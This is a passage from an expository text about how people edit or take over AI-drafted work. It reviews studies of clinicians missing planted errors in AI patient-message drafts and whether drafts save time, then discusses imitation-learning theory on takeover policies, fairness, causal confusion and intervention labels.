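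Cooperation does not explain everything. Participants in the opinion experiments took the survey after they had finished writing, when they no longer had a text to fit in with, and their answers had still moved. Learning from a good argument would also be a sensible reason to change an answer, but people who read the arguments as a list changed their minds less. That comparison isn't decisive, because people may skim a list and read more carefully when a suggestion appears in their own sentence. Few participants noticed the influence, but that doesn't rule out cooperation, since people often cooperate out of habit.

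Three additions to the four-group experiment could separate the explanations. First, some participants could have a button that deletes the opening, and extra time to start again. If far fewer of them offer discounts, the others were mostly saving effort. Second, some openings could lead towards an offer that the company's policy forbids. A cooperative writer has a good reason to stop there, so one who completes the offer was probably not paying attention to the policy. Third, participants could later choose between two finished replies to a similar complaint, one with a discount and one without. Someone who offered a discount but prefers the reply without one was probably following the draft against her own judgement.

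The size of the change matters more to someone training an imitator than whether the change was reasonable, but the reason for it matters when choosing a remedy. If the representative offered a discount to be cooperative, the program could delete its unfinished promise before handing over. If she hadn't checked the policy, it could show her the relevant rule beside the draft.

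## Checking whether people catch errors when they finish a machine's draft

Someone who finishes a machine's draft inherits its mistakes as well as its ideas. Doctors' replies to patients are a good place to count the mistakes that get through, because hospital software stores the patient's message, the machine's draft and the reply the doctor sent. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 such sets from about three months at Stanford.

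In most of these systems, a language model drafts a reply to each message, and the doctor starts from either the draft or a blank page. This isn't quite a takeover, because the drafts are complete. The doctor can send a draft unchanged, while the sales representative has to write at least the end of her letter. Having to write may make her more alert than the doctor, or it may occupy her so much that she doesn't check what the machine wrote.

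### Four planted errors

In a 2025 study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, with draft replies to review, edit and "send". Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

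At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one corrected all four errors. Between seven and nine physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four more must have edited each draft and still left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that someone has checked the rest of the text.

In a survey afterwards, 95 per cent of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent trusted them and 80 per cent said they reduced mental effort. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that 70 per cent considered them accurate and 75 per cent safe. These ratings are a poor check on safety, since a physician who doesn't notice an error has no reason to rate the draft lower for it.

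With only 20 participants, an observed miss rate of 65 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 82 per cent, so the experiment can't show which kind of error is hardest to catch. Errors in real drafts may also be rarer than four in 18, and Biro and colleagues expect people to become less vigilant as drafts become more reliable. But physicians may take more care when the patient is real.

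A bigger limitation is that all the physicians worked from drafts. Someone who hadn't read the latest vaccination guidance might have given outdated advice without a draft too. A trial of diagnostic advice included the missing comparison. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. Those randomly assigned to receive suggestions with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose suggestions had none. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which appears to report the same trial, places it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Wrong suggestions can impair diagnostic reasoning even among physicians trained to use AI, although advice on a case differs from a draft.

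People can catch many more errors when they know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician can check a note about her own appointment against her memory, but a doctor answering a patient's message has no such memory. The paper also explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

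### How close edited replies stay to the draft

Missed errors are an extreme case of a draft's influence on the person editing it. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston answered messages from fictitious cancer patients as they normally would, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

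The edited replies also stayed close to the drafts in content. When other physicians sorted the content into ten categories, the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts but differed clearly from the replies doctors wrote alone. Doctors writing alone more often told patients to come in for an examination or said what they would do next. The drafts contained more general education and more advice on self-care and on what to do if symptoms changed.

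Doctors also agreed with each other more after editing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their score rose from 0.10 to 0.52. As with Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, they may have agreed more only because they had all seen the same text.

Leaving a draft mostly alone is often reasonable. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, the doctors judged 58 per cent of the drafts acceptable without editing. But in 11 of 156 assessments they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unchanged, and in one they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

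Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India why they changed or kept a draft. The surgeons had answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft, and telling the model how to revise its draft. One draft told the patient to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but he kept the draft's advice because it was "not completely wrong". His takeover policy therefore differs from his uninterrupted policy on that question, and a log would record one week as his advice.

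Even so, the drafts improved the answers overall. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They gave 14 harmful ratings to answers written from scratch, 7 to edited drafts and 5 to drafts that the model had revised. Answers written from scratch are a useful comparison, but they aren't always right, and the surgeons' were often very short. When one patient asked whether to take blood-pressure medicine on the day of surgery, the whole answer was to follow the doctor's instructions carefully.

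### Whether drafts save time

The eye surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer and 28 seconds to handle a draft. But they edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing an answer. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each. Those drafts were around 360 characters long, which takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so the surgeons had about six seconds left to read the question and judge the answer.

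Nearly all the time saved therefore came from drafts that the surgeons sent unchanged, and that saving is useful only if those drafts were correct. The comparison may slightly understate the time saved by editing, because the drafts that needed changes may have concerned harder questions, which would also have taken longer to answer from scratch. Telling the model what to change was slower, at 85 seconds for each draft revised this way.

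Studies of doctors at work have found little or no time saving. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) measured how long 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital spent on 919 replies between March and June 2024. The table gives median times, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| How the reply began | Reading before starting | Writing or editing | Total |
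|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, at least 10% kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

Clinicians who kept a useful part of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading. Their total time did not differ significantly from the total for replies started on a blank page. Clinicians discarded almost all of the draft in 302 of the 529 replies that began with one. They chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three rows may also have differed in difficulty.

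*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) had a stronger design. The 2023 study randomly assigned 52 volunteers in San Diego to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 physicians who never got them. The drafts increased reading time by 21.8 per cent and reply length by 17.9 per cent, but did not significantly change the time spent replying.

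*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. On average, clinicians used 20 per cent of the available drafts. The time from opening a message to sending a reply rose by about 12 seconds, which is within the range of chance. Clinicians could still have saved time on the drafts they used. If each of those drafts saved 30 seconds, the average over all replies would fall by only about six seconds, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

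*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4 per cent, among 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds and the others 355. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135 per cent to the time needed to read the patient's message. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds 27, so a clinician who reads one unused draft for each one she uses would lose more time than the 24 seconds the used draft saves.

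*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 American studies and found no strong evidence that drafts save time, although clinicians often felt that they did. At Stanford, average task load among the 73 clinicians who completed both surveys fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100. The Stanford study had no comparison group, but the relief is plausible, since the eye surgeons also found writing from scratch the most demanding of the three methods. Editing can be less tiring than writing without being faster, and some of the relief may come from checking less.

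Results for medical notes are similarly mixed. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a 2026 study of 68 orthopaedic visits, physicians took an average of 55 seconds to edit a machine's note and 81 seconds to write their own. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a 2026 study of emergency departments, AI-assisted notes at first seemed to need 22 seconds less editing, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared each of 164 clinicians with themselves.

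People can save more time when the machine does more of the job. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing an AI system's consultation than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. They still thought that 40 per cent of the sections they reviewed needed changes likely to matter clinically.

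### What the Dartmouth study measured

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately, and inferred how much a clinician would have to change. Dartmouth College's July 2026 announcement of the paper said that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves, but no clinician edited the drafts in the study and nobody was timed.

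Their main score counts matching content. Suppose a doctor's reply has four sentences and the draft has ten, of which two match hers. She would have to delete eight sentences and add two. The draft covers half of her reply (a recall of 0.5), and a fifth of the draft is usable (a precision of 0.2). The score combines these as 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as the share of editing work that the draft saves, if deleting and adding count equally. In practice, writing one new sentence takes a doctor much longer than deleting eight, which can be done in a second or two.

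Three small language models without special training averaged only 0.10 on 300 real messages, and the best adaptation methods reached only 0.14. Almost all of the 146,000 conversations in the announcement were training data.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that adapting the models reduced editing by 26 per cent, but leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* reported the figure as a 26 per cent cut in the time physicians spent editing, which nobody had measured. Tim Burdick, one of the researchers, guesses that drafts help substantially only if doctors change less than 30 per cent of the text.

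Light editing may not save much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8 per cent of the text in 24 reports but did not report saving significant time, since they still had to check all of it. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) asked clinicians to rate how much editing machine-written replies to 51 patient messages would need, so it estimated effort but did not measure time.

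The Dartmouth score probably overstates how much doctors edit, because it assumes that they would turn the draft into the reply they would have written themselves. The oncologists studied by Chen and colleagues did not do this. However, the same assumption makes the score useful to someone training a model to imitate clinicians, because it estimates how far the draft is from what the clinician would have written without it, whether or not she would correct the difference.

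### Testing a system with planted errors

A designer can test a drafting program by planting errors in it, as Biro and colleagues did, and adding the comparisons that their experiment lacked. Take the letter-writing program. The tester needs cases with a known right answer, such as a client whose order came three weeks late, who also asks for a copy of the invoice, and whom company policy allows a discount of at most 5 per cent. Each case should exist in four versions:

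- a blank page
- a correct draft
- a draft with a wrong statement, such as an offer of 15 per cent
- a draft with an omission, such as no mention of the invoice

Each participant sees each case only once, in a version chosen at random. Readers who don't know which version the participant saw then check whether the finished letter contains the fault. The figures below are invented.

| Fault in the finished letter | Blank page | Correct draft | Faulty draft |
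|---|---|---|---|
| Discount too high | 5% | 2% | 45% |
| Invoice request ignored | 40% | 3% | 65% |

The faulty draft increases wrong discounts by 40 percentage points and forgotten invoices by 25. People still miss the omitted invoice more often than the wrong discount, because many forget the invoice even without the faulty draft. A tester who didn't have the first column would wrongly conclude that omissions are the greater danger.

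The table also shows how good the drafts have to be. If a share *f* of drafts offers too much, 45*f* + 2(1 − *f*) per cent of the finished letters will too. This exceeds the 5 per cent for letters written from a blank page once *f* is above about 7 per cent. Drafts lead to more letters without the invoice only if more than about 60 per cent of the drafts leave it out.

Comparing stored drafts with the replies people sent can suggest which errors to plant, but it shows only the mistakes that someone corrected. An expert should therefore also check a sample of drafts that people sent unchanged. Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, so the test is expensive. To tell a 40 per cent miss rate from a 60 per cent one, a tester needs about 100 letters with planted errors in each group, and more if the same person writes several of them.

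The tester should time reading and editing separately, and the total should include time spent on drafts that people read and then discarded. The tester should compare everyone who received a draft with everyone who received a blank page, because comparing only the edited drafts would repeat the problem with the eye surgeons' figures. The tester should also count the correct sentences that people made wrong.

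A test of takeover should have the program stop halfway through the letter, with the planted error in the part it has already written. Comparing these letters with finished drafts that contain the same error would show whether having to write the ending makes people more careful about the beginning.

The same cases can then test a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light won't help when the other models make the same mistake. To help people catch omissions,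 the letter-writing program could list all the client's requests beside the draft.

### Code that an agent leaves unfinished

The test can be adapted for a programmer who takes over from a coding agent. A wrong statement corresponds to code that produces a wrong result, and an omission to a missing safeguard, such as a check for empty files. The doctors' miss rates don't apply here, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. But running it reveals only the faults that someone thought to test for, so omissions may go unnoticed more often than wrong results, especially if the agent also wrote the tests.

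The experimenter would stop the agent at a fixed point and plant one defect of each kind in its work. Some programmers would continue from there, and others would start the same task from scratch. Each would work until they considered the task finished, and the experimenter would run hidden tests on the result. Programmers who delete the agent's code and start again should stay in the takeover group, since the time they spent reading it is part of the time the takeover took.

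## Why an action taken after a takeover is not a plain sample of the demonstrator

When doctors edit a machine's draft, the replies they send differ from the ones they write alone. An imitator trained on the edited replies learns how the demonstrator finishes a machine's work, which may not be how she does her own. How much this matters depends on what the imitator should reproduce and why the demonstrator acted differently.

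### Two policies for the same text

Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, such as the client's complaint and the words of the reply, let *q* be the query record, and let *a* be the demonstrator's next action. Her takeover policy is *T*(*a* | *h*, *q*). Her uninterrupted policy is *U*(*a* | *h*), which does not depend on *q* because she has chosen every action herself.

If the letter so far is "To make up for the delay", the policy *U* gives the probabilities of her next words when she wrote that phrase, and the policy *T* gives them when the program wrote it. *T* and *U* can differ even if the program writes only phrases that she often uses, so this problem is distinct from the better-known one of a machine drifting into situations its demonstrator would never have created.

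Cohen and colleagues call a demonstrator "fair" if her next action does not depend on the query record, so that *T* and *U* are always equal. They define a fair environment in the same way, so a client who answers an email more curtly because a program wrote it is unfair. Other theoretical work assumes a fair demonstrator. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the mentor's action depends only on the current state, so it can't depend on who caused that state.

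### How the imitator weighs its models of her

Cohen and colleagues give every model of the demonstrator on the imitator's list a starting weight for how plausible it is before any evidence. Each time the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability of that action under the model, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged, because they provide no evidence about her.

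In the earlier letter example, one model gives "a discount" a probability of 0.7 and "a refund" 0.2, and the other has these figures reversed. If the models start with equal weights and she chooses a discount, the weights become 78 and 22 per cent. If she chooses a discount again, they become 92 and 8 per cent.

A setting called α determines which models the imitator shortlists. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model above it. If α is 0.1, the second model drops off after two discounts, and the imitator stops querying because there is no disagreement left. If α is 0.01, this happens only after she chooses a discount four times in a row. A smaller α therefore means more queries but less risk of dropping the correct model because of a few unusual choices.

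The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it. After 1,000 steps of the travel-agency simulation, the best-supported model gave one restaurant recommendation a probability of 0.22, but the imitator chose it with a probability of 0.11. As long as the correct model is on the shortlist, the lowest probability can't exceed the demonstrator's own, so the imitator never picks an action by itself with a higher probability than she would.

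### What an imitator learns from an unfair demonstrator

The first three theorems that Cohen and colleagues prove do not require fairness.

By Theorem 1, the sum of the cubed query probabilities over an endless run has a finite expected value. Queries therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. For example, if the probability of a query at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

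By Theorem 2, the chance that the correct model ever drops off the shortlist is at most α divided by that model's starting weight. By Theorem 3, if the correct model never drops off, the imitator's probabilities of picking each action by itself converge to the demonstrator's.

The travel-agency simulation shows that a small α strengthens one guarantee but weakens another. With about half a million models, equal starting weights and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of ever losing the correct model was at most about five in a billion. With the same figures, the limit in Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for a run with only about 500 queries. The theorem proves that queries eventually become rare, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many there will be.

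An imitator can thus converge even if the demonstrator is unfair, but it converges to her takeover policy. Its models can use the query record, so one of them could represent a person who offers more discounts when a program wrote the previous sentence. As queries become rarer, the imitator writes nearly everything in the history. It then gets good evidence of how she continues a letter the machine started, but very little evidence of how she continues her own.

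All the theorems also assume that a correct model of the demonstrator is on the original list. If the programmer leaves the query record out of the models' input, the list includes only models of fair demonstrators. If the real demonstrator is unfair, no model on the list is correct, and even the first three theorems don't apply. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. Their simulation doesn't test unfairness, because the simulated travel agent considers only which client needs a restaurant and is therefore fair.

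### The cost of a small difference

Theorems 4 and 5 do require fairness, because they compare a world where the imitator is at work with one where the demonstrator does everything herself. Theorem 4 limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of events in the two worlds. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. Over *t* steps it grows no faster than *t* to the power of two-thirds, so the average divergence per step falls towards zero.

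By Theorem 5, a disaster that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, such as telling one client what another pays, is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The guarantee is weak because the upper bound on the probability of the disaster under the imitator shrinks much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator.

Both proofs start from a single step. If the correct model is on the shortlist, the imitator picks action *a* by itself with probability at most *T*(*a*). It queries with probability θ, and the demonstrator then picks *a* with probability *T*(*a*), so the total probability of *a* is at most (1 + θ)*T*(*a*). If the demonstrator is fair, *T* equals *U*, so each step makes a given course of events at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with her alone. Multiplying these factors over all steps gives the limit for the whole run.

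Cohen and colleagues' inequality extends easily to a slightly unfair demonstrator, though they do not calculate this limit themselves. Suppose the environment is fair, and *T*(*a*) is never more than 1 + *e* times *U*(*a*), for any action at any step. Each step then contributes an extra factor of up to 1 + *e*, so *t* steps contribute up to (1 + *e*)^*t*.

| Steps | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0.05 |
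|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 132 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 145 | 39 billion |

To keep the extra factor below 2 over 500 steps, *e* must be less than about 0.0014.

These are worst cases, because a course of events becomes 145 times as likely only if every one of its 500 steps is an action whose probability has risen by the full 1 per cent. Since probabilities add up to 1, other actions must have become less likely, and most runs contain some of each. Suppose the representative offers a discount in 50 per cent of her own letters and in 50.5 per cent of those she takes over. The chance that 100 letters all contain a discount rises by a factor of 2.7, from about 8 in 10³¹ to 21 in 10³¹, but the expected number of discounts rises only from 50 to 50.5. A disaster that requires a single wrong decision, such as approving a forbidden refund, becomes about 1 per cent more likely, even if it could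 happen at any of 500 steps.

Theorem 4 no longer guarantees that the average divergence per step falls to zero, but the extra amount is at most ln(1 + *e*), or about 0.01 when *e* is 0.01.

The difference may be larger than 1 per cent, though. Opinionated writing assistants roughly doubled the share of sentences that supported their assigned view, although that experiment tested suggestions, not takeovers. The limit on *e* also has to hold for rare actions. If the representative never offers compensation in a letter she writes alone but sometimes does so after a program's opening, *U* is zero and *T* is not, so no value of *e* is large enough and the calculation gives no limit.

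### Plans that the machine cannot see

A demonstrator can be unfair even if she doesn't care who wrote the text, because her own earlier words, unlike a machine's, reflect her plans.

The reason is that observing an action differs from performing it. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain this with a lawn sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. Someone who sees how long it has been running can infer something about the season, but someone who turns it on herself learns nothing about the season from the fact that it is on. Researchers call drawing the inference conditioning on the action, and setting the action from outside intervening.

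*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this distinction to machines that learn from recordings of an expert. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings don't show how she knows. A model trained on them learns that an opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half. It makes this error because it conditions on its own choice as if the expert had made it.

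This example also violates the other part of the fairness definition, because the outcome depends on who acted as well as on the action. A box always contains the prize if the expert opens it, but only half the time if the machine does.

The error can persist over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and an expert who chose the best one in 60 per cent of rounds. An imitator that treated its own choices as evidence of the expert's preference settled on a poor machine in two of three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions instead, it chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often the error occurs.

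In a takeover, the hidden information may be the demonstrator's plan. Suppose the representative has one of two equally likely plans for a complaint, and the program can't see which. Under plan F she means to offer financial compensation, and under plan I she means mainly to give information. She would open with "To make up for the delay" with probability 0.9 under F and 0.1 under I. After that opening, she would offer a discount (action X) with probability 0.8 under F and 0.2 under I.

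If she wrote the opening herself, it is evidence of her plan. By Bayes' rule, the probability of F is then (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. If the program wrote the opening, its effect depends on how she treats it.

| Who wrote the opening | Probability of plan F | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| She did | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| The program, and she keeps to her own plan | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
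| The program, and she takes it as proof that F is right | 1 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the machine's opening has not influenced her, because under each plan she acts exactly as she would have after writing the opening herself. Her takeover policy still differs from her uninterrupted policy, because the opening no longer reveals which plan she has. The probability that she does not offer a discount rises from 0.26 to 0.50, so *e* is at least 0.92 for this step. In the third row, *e* is about 0.08.

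An average can hide these differences. If 80 per cent of representatives took the program's opening as proof of F and 20 per cent ignored it, the average probability of X would also be 0.74.

The figure the program should learn depends on why she chooses F or I. If she chooses by taste, the program can reproduce her mixture of letters by using 0.74 after its own opening. But she may choose F because the client threatened by phone to leave. The program's opening gives no evidence about that call, so 0.5 is the best estimate of what she would do for this client. A demonstrator who treats the opening as proof of F teaches the program 0.8, which is wrong in both cases.

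A label given after a takeover can therefore be more useful than a recording of uninterrupted work. Ortega and colleagues show that a machine learns to treat its past actions as interventions if it acts first and is then given the action the expert would have taken at that point as its label. Their expert knows the hidden facts and acts on them, like the representative in the second row. When such facts exist, no number of recordings of the expert working alone will remove the error.

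*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests training first on recordings, to learn the general structure of a task efficiently, and then on the correct probabilities, to remove the error. That would work only if the machine's actions before the takeover haven't influenced the people who supply the new labels.

The problem shrinks when the machine can observe more. If the program could read a note of the telephone call, its own opening would hardly affect its estimate of her plan. But the demonstrator often has information that the machine lacks. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a driver who hears a horn or screeching tyres, while the car relies on cameras or laser sensors.

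### Acting late or with part of the picture

After a takeover, the machine may have more information than the person. A car's sensors can record a motorcycle that the driver hasn't seen yet, since drivers may need ten seconds or more to work out what is around them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers who have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane pull out in front of it 5 per cent of the time, and those who haven't do so 60 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent have not noticed it just after taking over, 27 per cent pull out (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 60). Once the share who haven't noticed it falls to 10 per cent, 10.5 per cent pull out. The log records the motorcycle whether or not the driver noticed it, so an imitator would learn from these cases as if every driver who pulled out had done so in spite of the motorcycle.

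This difference fades as the driver catches up, unlike the effect of a hidden plan. But the fading does little to help an imitator that queries one step at a time, because most of its labels are the first action after a takeover.

Interventions can be late for other reasons. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that supervisors may be distracted, that small errors may become visible only after they add up, and that people who trust a robot wait to see whether it recovers. They saw such delays in people supervising a simulated car, some of whom took control too late to prevent a crash.

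A label from a late takeover can be a good sample of what the demonstrator does in the situation she takes over in. If she takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the imitator learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road, because she would rarely have driven so close to the tree herself.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid robot and three equally large sets of corrections. The trained robot averaged 4,165 points with short delays, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long delays. A program made the corrections because the robot is too hard for people to control, so the experiment isolates the effect of delay but doesn't show how long people's delays are. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) adds that real drivers' reaction times delay their responses and that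 the recorded corrections include some undesirable states. It also warns against expecting average drivers to intervene as consistently as experts.

Some direct evidence suggests that people act worse when they intervene than when they demonstrate a task. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people with experience of remote control supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The researchers estimated how long the arm would need to reach its goal after a person's action, compared with the best available action. On average, it would need 3.16 times as long for interventions and 1.91 times as long for demonstrations. In 30 per cent of the interventions, the arm ended up further from the goal.

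Comparing interventions with demonstrations does not isolate the effect of taking over, because interventions tended to begin when the robot had stalled and demonstrations did not. Some of the apparent mistakes may also not have been careless. Teegavarapu and colleagues think people sometimes followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. Someone who takes over halfway through an approach from the left may lose time by switching to the right, even though either approach works well from the start.

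Some training methods nevertheless treat every intervention as ideal. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows and demonstrates the best correction, and lists this assumption among its limitations.

### Who chooses the steps that become labels

In the design by Cohen and colleagues, queries do not bias what the imitator learns, even though they occur where its models disagree.

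The imitator calculates the probability of a query from the recorded history alone. Suppose this probability is 0.5 at some step, and the demonstrator then chooses a discount. The chance of both events is 0.5 × 0.7 if the first model of her is correct and 0.5 × 0.2 if the second is. The evidence favours the first model by 7 to 2 whatever the probability of a query, because that probability is a factor in both products and cancels. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on this cancellation.

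A program could therefore query the representative only about complaints and still learn correctly how she answers them. Someone who just counted the labels would overestimate how often she apologises overall, but a model that predicts each label from the history that preceded it avoids that mistake.

The cancellation fails if the decision to query depends on something that affects the person's action and is missing from the record. For example, a car might hand over only when a camera shows that the driver is watching the road. The labels then come only from attentive drivers, and if the log omits the camera's reading, the imitator's training data doesn't show this.

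When the person decides whether to take over, this problem is hard to avoid, because the action she has in mind influences that decision. Suppose the representative wants to offer a discount in 70 per cent of letters and a refund in 30 per cent. The program usually offers a discount, so she seldom takes over when she wants to offer one too.

| | Discount | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| How often she has it in mind | 70% | 30% |
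| Chance that she then intervenes | 10% | 90% |
| Share of all letters that yield this label | 7% | 27% |
| Share of the labels | 21% | 79% |

Each label correctly records what she wanted in that letter. But an imitator trained only on her interventions would learn to choose refunds most of the time, since they make up 79 per cent of the labels. The letters she leaves alone are also informative, because she had a discount in mind in 95 per cent of them.

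*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) formally models the decision to intervene. A person intervenes if the action she has in mind is better than the one she expects from the robot by enough to justify the effort. The probability that she intervenes is Φ(*V* − *R* − *c*), where *V* is the value of her action, *R* is the value she expects from the robot's, *c* is the effort, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If her action is better by exactly *c*, the probability is one half. If it is better by *c* + 2, the probability is about 98 per cent.

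The formula uses her expectation because she has to decide before she sees what the robot does. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar will probably stop it, even if it was about to slow down. She is less likely to stop it if the jar is plastic, because a collision would do less damage. So her labels depend on her opinion of the robot as well as on her preferences. If she comes to trust the robot more, she will intervene less often and in different situations, even though she would still do the task the same way herself.

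The supervisors in most of the experiments by Korkmaz and Bıyık were programs that followed this formula, so those experiments can't show that people follow it. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants tended to intervene when the robot had made little progress for a while, and that the quality of its latest action was a poor predictor of when they would intervene. This is partly reassuring, because a log of the robot's movements also records stalls. If stalls alone determined when people intervened, their choice of steps would be as harmless as the imitator's.

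But stalls explain only a small part of the timing. Teegavarapu and colleagues used recent progress to predict interventions in held-out data. They caught 61 per cent of the interventions, but only 17.5 per cent of their predictions were right, compared with 8 per cent for random guesses made as often as people intervened. The rest may depend on things missing from the log, including what the person wanted to do instead.

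## Collecting takeover data and training on it

Takeover labels can be late, careless or influenced by the machine's earlier work. Engineers still collect them because a person demonstrating a task alone seldom makes the mistakes that a system trained to imitate them makes, so recordings of demonstrations seldom show how to recover from those mistakes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an imitator errs on a share ε of steps in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. One error tends to lead to others, because it takes the imitator into unfamiliar situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the expected number of errors over *T* steps can therefore grow in proportion to *T*²ε, rather than *T*ε.

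In one cited example, a wrong output makes every later output wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of ε per step, the expected number of wrong outputs over *T* steps is then exactly *T*/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1))/(4ε). An error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps gives about 29 wrong outputs, instead of the one expected if errors did not affect later steps.

Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels for the situations that the imitator itself reaches:

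1. The demonstrator does the task, and the imitator trains on the recordings.
2. The imitator does the task, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken.
3. The imitator trains again on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

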